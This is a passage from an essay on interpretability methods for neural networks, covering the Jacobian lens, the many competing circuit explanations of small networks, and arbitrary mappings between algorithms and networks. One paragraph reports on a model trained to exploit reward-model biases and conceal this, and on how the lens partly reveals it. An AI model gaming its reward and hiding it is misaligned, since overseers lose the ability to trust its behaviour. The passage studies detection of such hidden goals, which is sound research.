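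### Swapping a spider for an ant

Many steps in a language model's computation correspond to words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a way to find them, called the Jacobian lens. At each layer, the method calculates how a small change in the model's inner values would affect the score of every token, at that point or later in the text, and averages this over 1,000 prompts. This gives each token its own direction in the space of inner values. When the values lie strongly in a token's direction, the model is disposed to produce that token if the occasion arises.

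Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their tests on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and the model answered 8. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the inner values and left everything else alone, the model answered 6.

Repeating this kind of swap with 50 prompts that need an unstated intermediate step changed the answer as expected in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate words takes effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number, and that the swap doesn't work merely because the direction for "spider" contains some "8".

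A harder test is whether one swap works for many questions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China", the answers about the capital, the language and the continent all changed. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Country swaps worked best, and number swaps worked poorly.

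These results help people understand why an output arose, because they support correct predictions about altered cases. But they cover only part of the computation. The directions the lens finds account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal values, and the lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It finds only concepts that a single token can express.

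The 10 per cent may matter more than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into the part that the lens can express and the much larger remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when they stopped the remainder from affecting the small part later on.

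Other abilities depend much less on these directions. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens can explain little of how the model produces Spanish grammar.

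The lens may also help people predict behaviour they haven't yet seen. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score its answers, and to conceal this. On ordinary prompts, including a sum and a request for a banana bread recipe, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's top 25 words. They never did in a version without this training. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to count because they already knew what the model was hiding. An investigator who didn't know would have to pick out those two words from a long list.

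### Forty-five thousand explanations of exclusive-or

Each of these studies presents an explanation that fits the evidence, but other explanations might fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one that computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each.

There are several ways to build exclusive-or from simpler logical operations. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both", and another is "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the other way round". Explaining the network requires identifying which operations it uses and which units carry them out.

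Méloux and colleagues used both of the usual methods to search for explanations of how a network computes exclusive-or. They first looked for circuits, here meaning parts of the network that still compute exclusive-or when everything else is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. Each allowed an average of about 536 consistent readings of its units as logical operations, making 45,543 explanations in all. They then started with just two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where the steps of each might occur. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to locate them.

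As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

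The number of circuits is less alarming than it looks, because a part of a network that can do a job alone isn't necessarily what does it when the whole network is running. A bicycle with two brakes can stop with either one, so an engineer who removes one brake at a time will find two "perfect circuits" for stopping, but neither test shows which brake the rider uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify leaving anything out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would help, since one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

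Another reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter. In a dispute over one method of locating algorithms in networks, critics objected that its interventions might activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works. The method's defenders answered that its explanations still let people predict and control the network. This is fair if prediction and control are the aim, but someone who wants to know why the network gave an output on an ordinary run has more reason to care whether the pathway was dormant.

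Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently from their toy networks, but they say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should show why.

### A map from any algorithm to any network

A second difficulty lies in how researchers translate between a network's inner values and the steps of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it.

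Their proof needs some further assumptions. The possible inputs must form a list, which can be endless. Different inputs must produce different inner values at every layer, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network also needs enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues think these conditions are usually reasonable, though some can fail in practice.

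The result holds because inner values that are different for every input identify the input, so a complicated enough translation can look up the input and itself supply everything the algorithm would have computed from it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam similarly argued in 1988 that any ordinary physical object carries out every finite program if we are free to choose the interpretation.

Sutter and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm first determines whether the names recur in the same or reverse order, then uses that to pick the name. To test whether a network uses this step, they copied the internal values that supposedly encode the order from its run on one sentence into its run on another, and checked whether the answer switched to the other name.

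With a complicated translation, the answers always changed as the algorithm predicted, even in untrained language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. With linear translations, which only rotate the space of inner values, the fit became nearly perfect only in a fully trained model, and it improved during training at about the same rate as the model's performance.

This makes linear translations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the intuition formally, and some networks seem to store information in other ways. They also found that the complicated translations had low accuracy when the test sentences used different names from the sentences used to fit them. We learn little about a network from an explanation that works only for the names a researcher has already used.

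The mapping result therefore barely weakens the account of modular addition. Nanda and colleagues used linear methods to read the waves from the network, and tested their formulas on the network itself. The Jacobian lens is also linear, and Gurnee and colleagues fixed its directions by averaging over prompts before they tested any hypothesis about spiders. Neither group adjusted a complicated translation until a favoured algorithm fitted.

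### Too many explanations, or too few?

A network can have many explanations without anything being hidden. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. A physicist who knows both understands a pendulum better than one who knows only one of them. Likewise, if two explanations of a network make the same predictions for every change to its inputs or weights, someone who knows both understands the network better.

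If two explanations of a network imply different results for some change to it, someone can make the change, run the network and see which explanation was right. The demon could do this for every possible change to the exclusive-or network and every larger one, so it could settle every disagreement of this kind. People can try only a small fraction of the changes to a language model. Several explanations may pass every test people have time to run, leaving them unable to tell which would fail the next one. This practical opacity affects understanding more than prediction, because people can still get the output by running the network.

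Neither Méloux's results nor Sutter's give any reason to believe there is a further fact about which algorithm a network "really" uses, beyond how it behaves under every possible change. It is hard to say what such a fact would consist in. If there were one, no experiment could reveal it, so it might be opaque to every reasoner who has to learn from experiments.

These results create a small problem for Hills's account of understanding, because two of her six abilities require a person to give "the right explanation" of an outcome, as if there were only one. A person seems to understand the exclusive-or network well enough if she can give any explanation that holds up under changes and say which changes it covers. She would understand more if she also knew how that explanation relates to the others.
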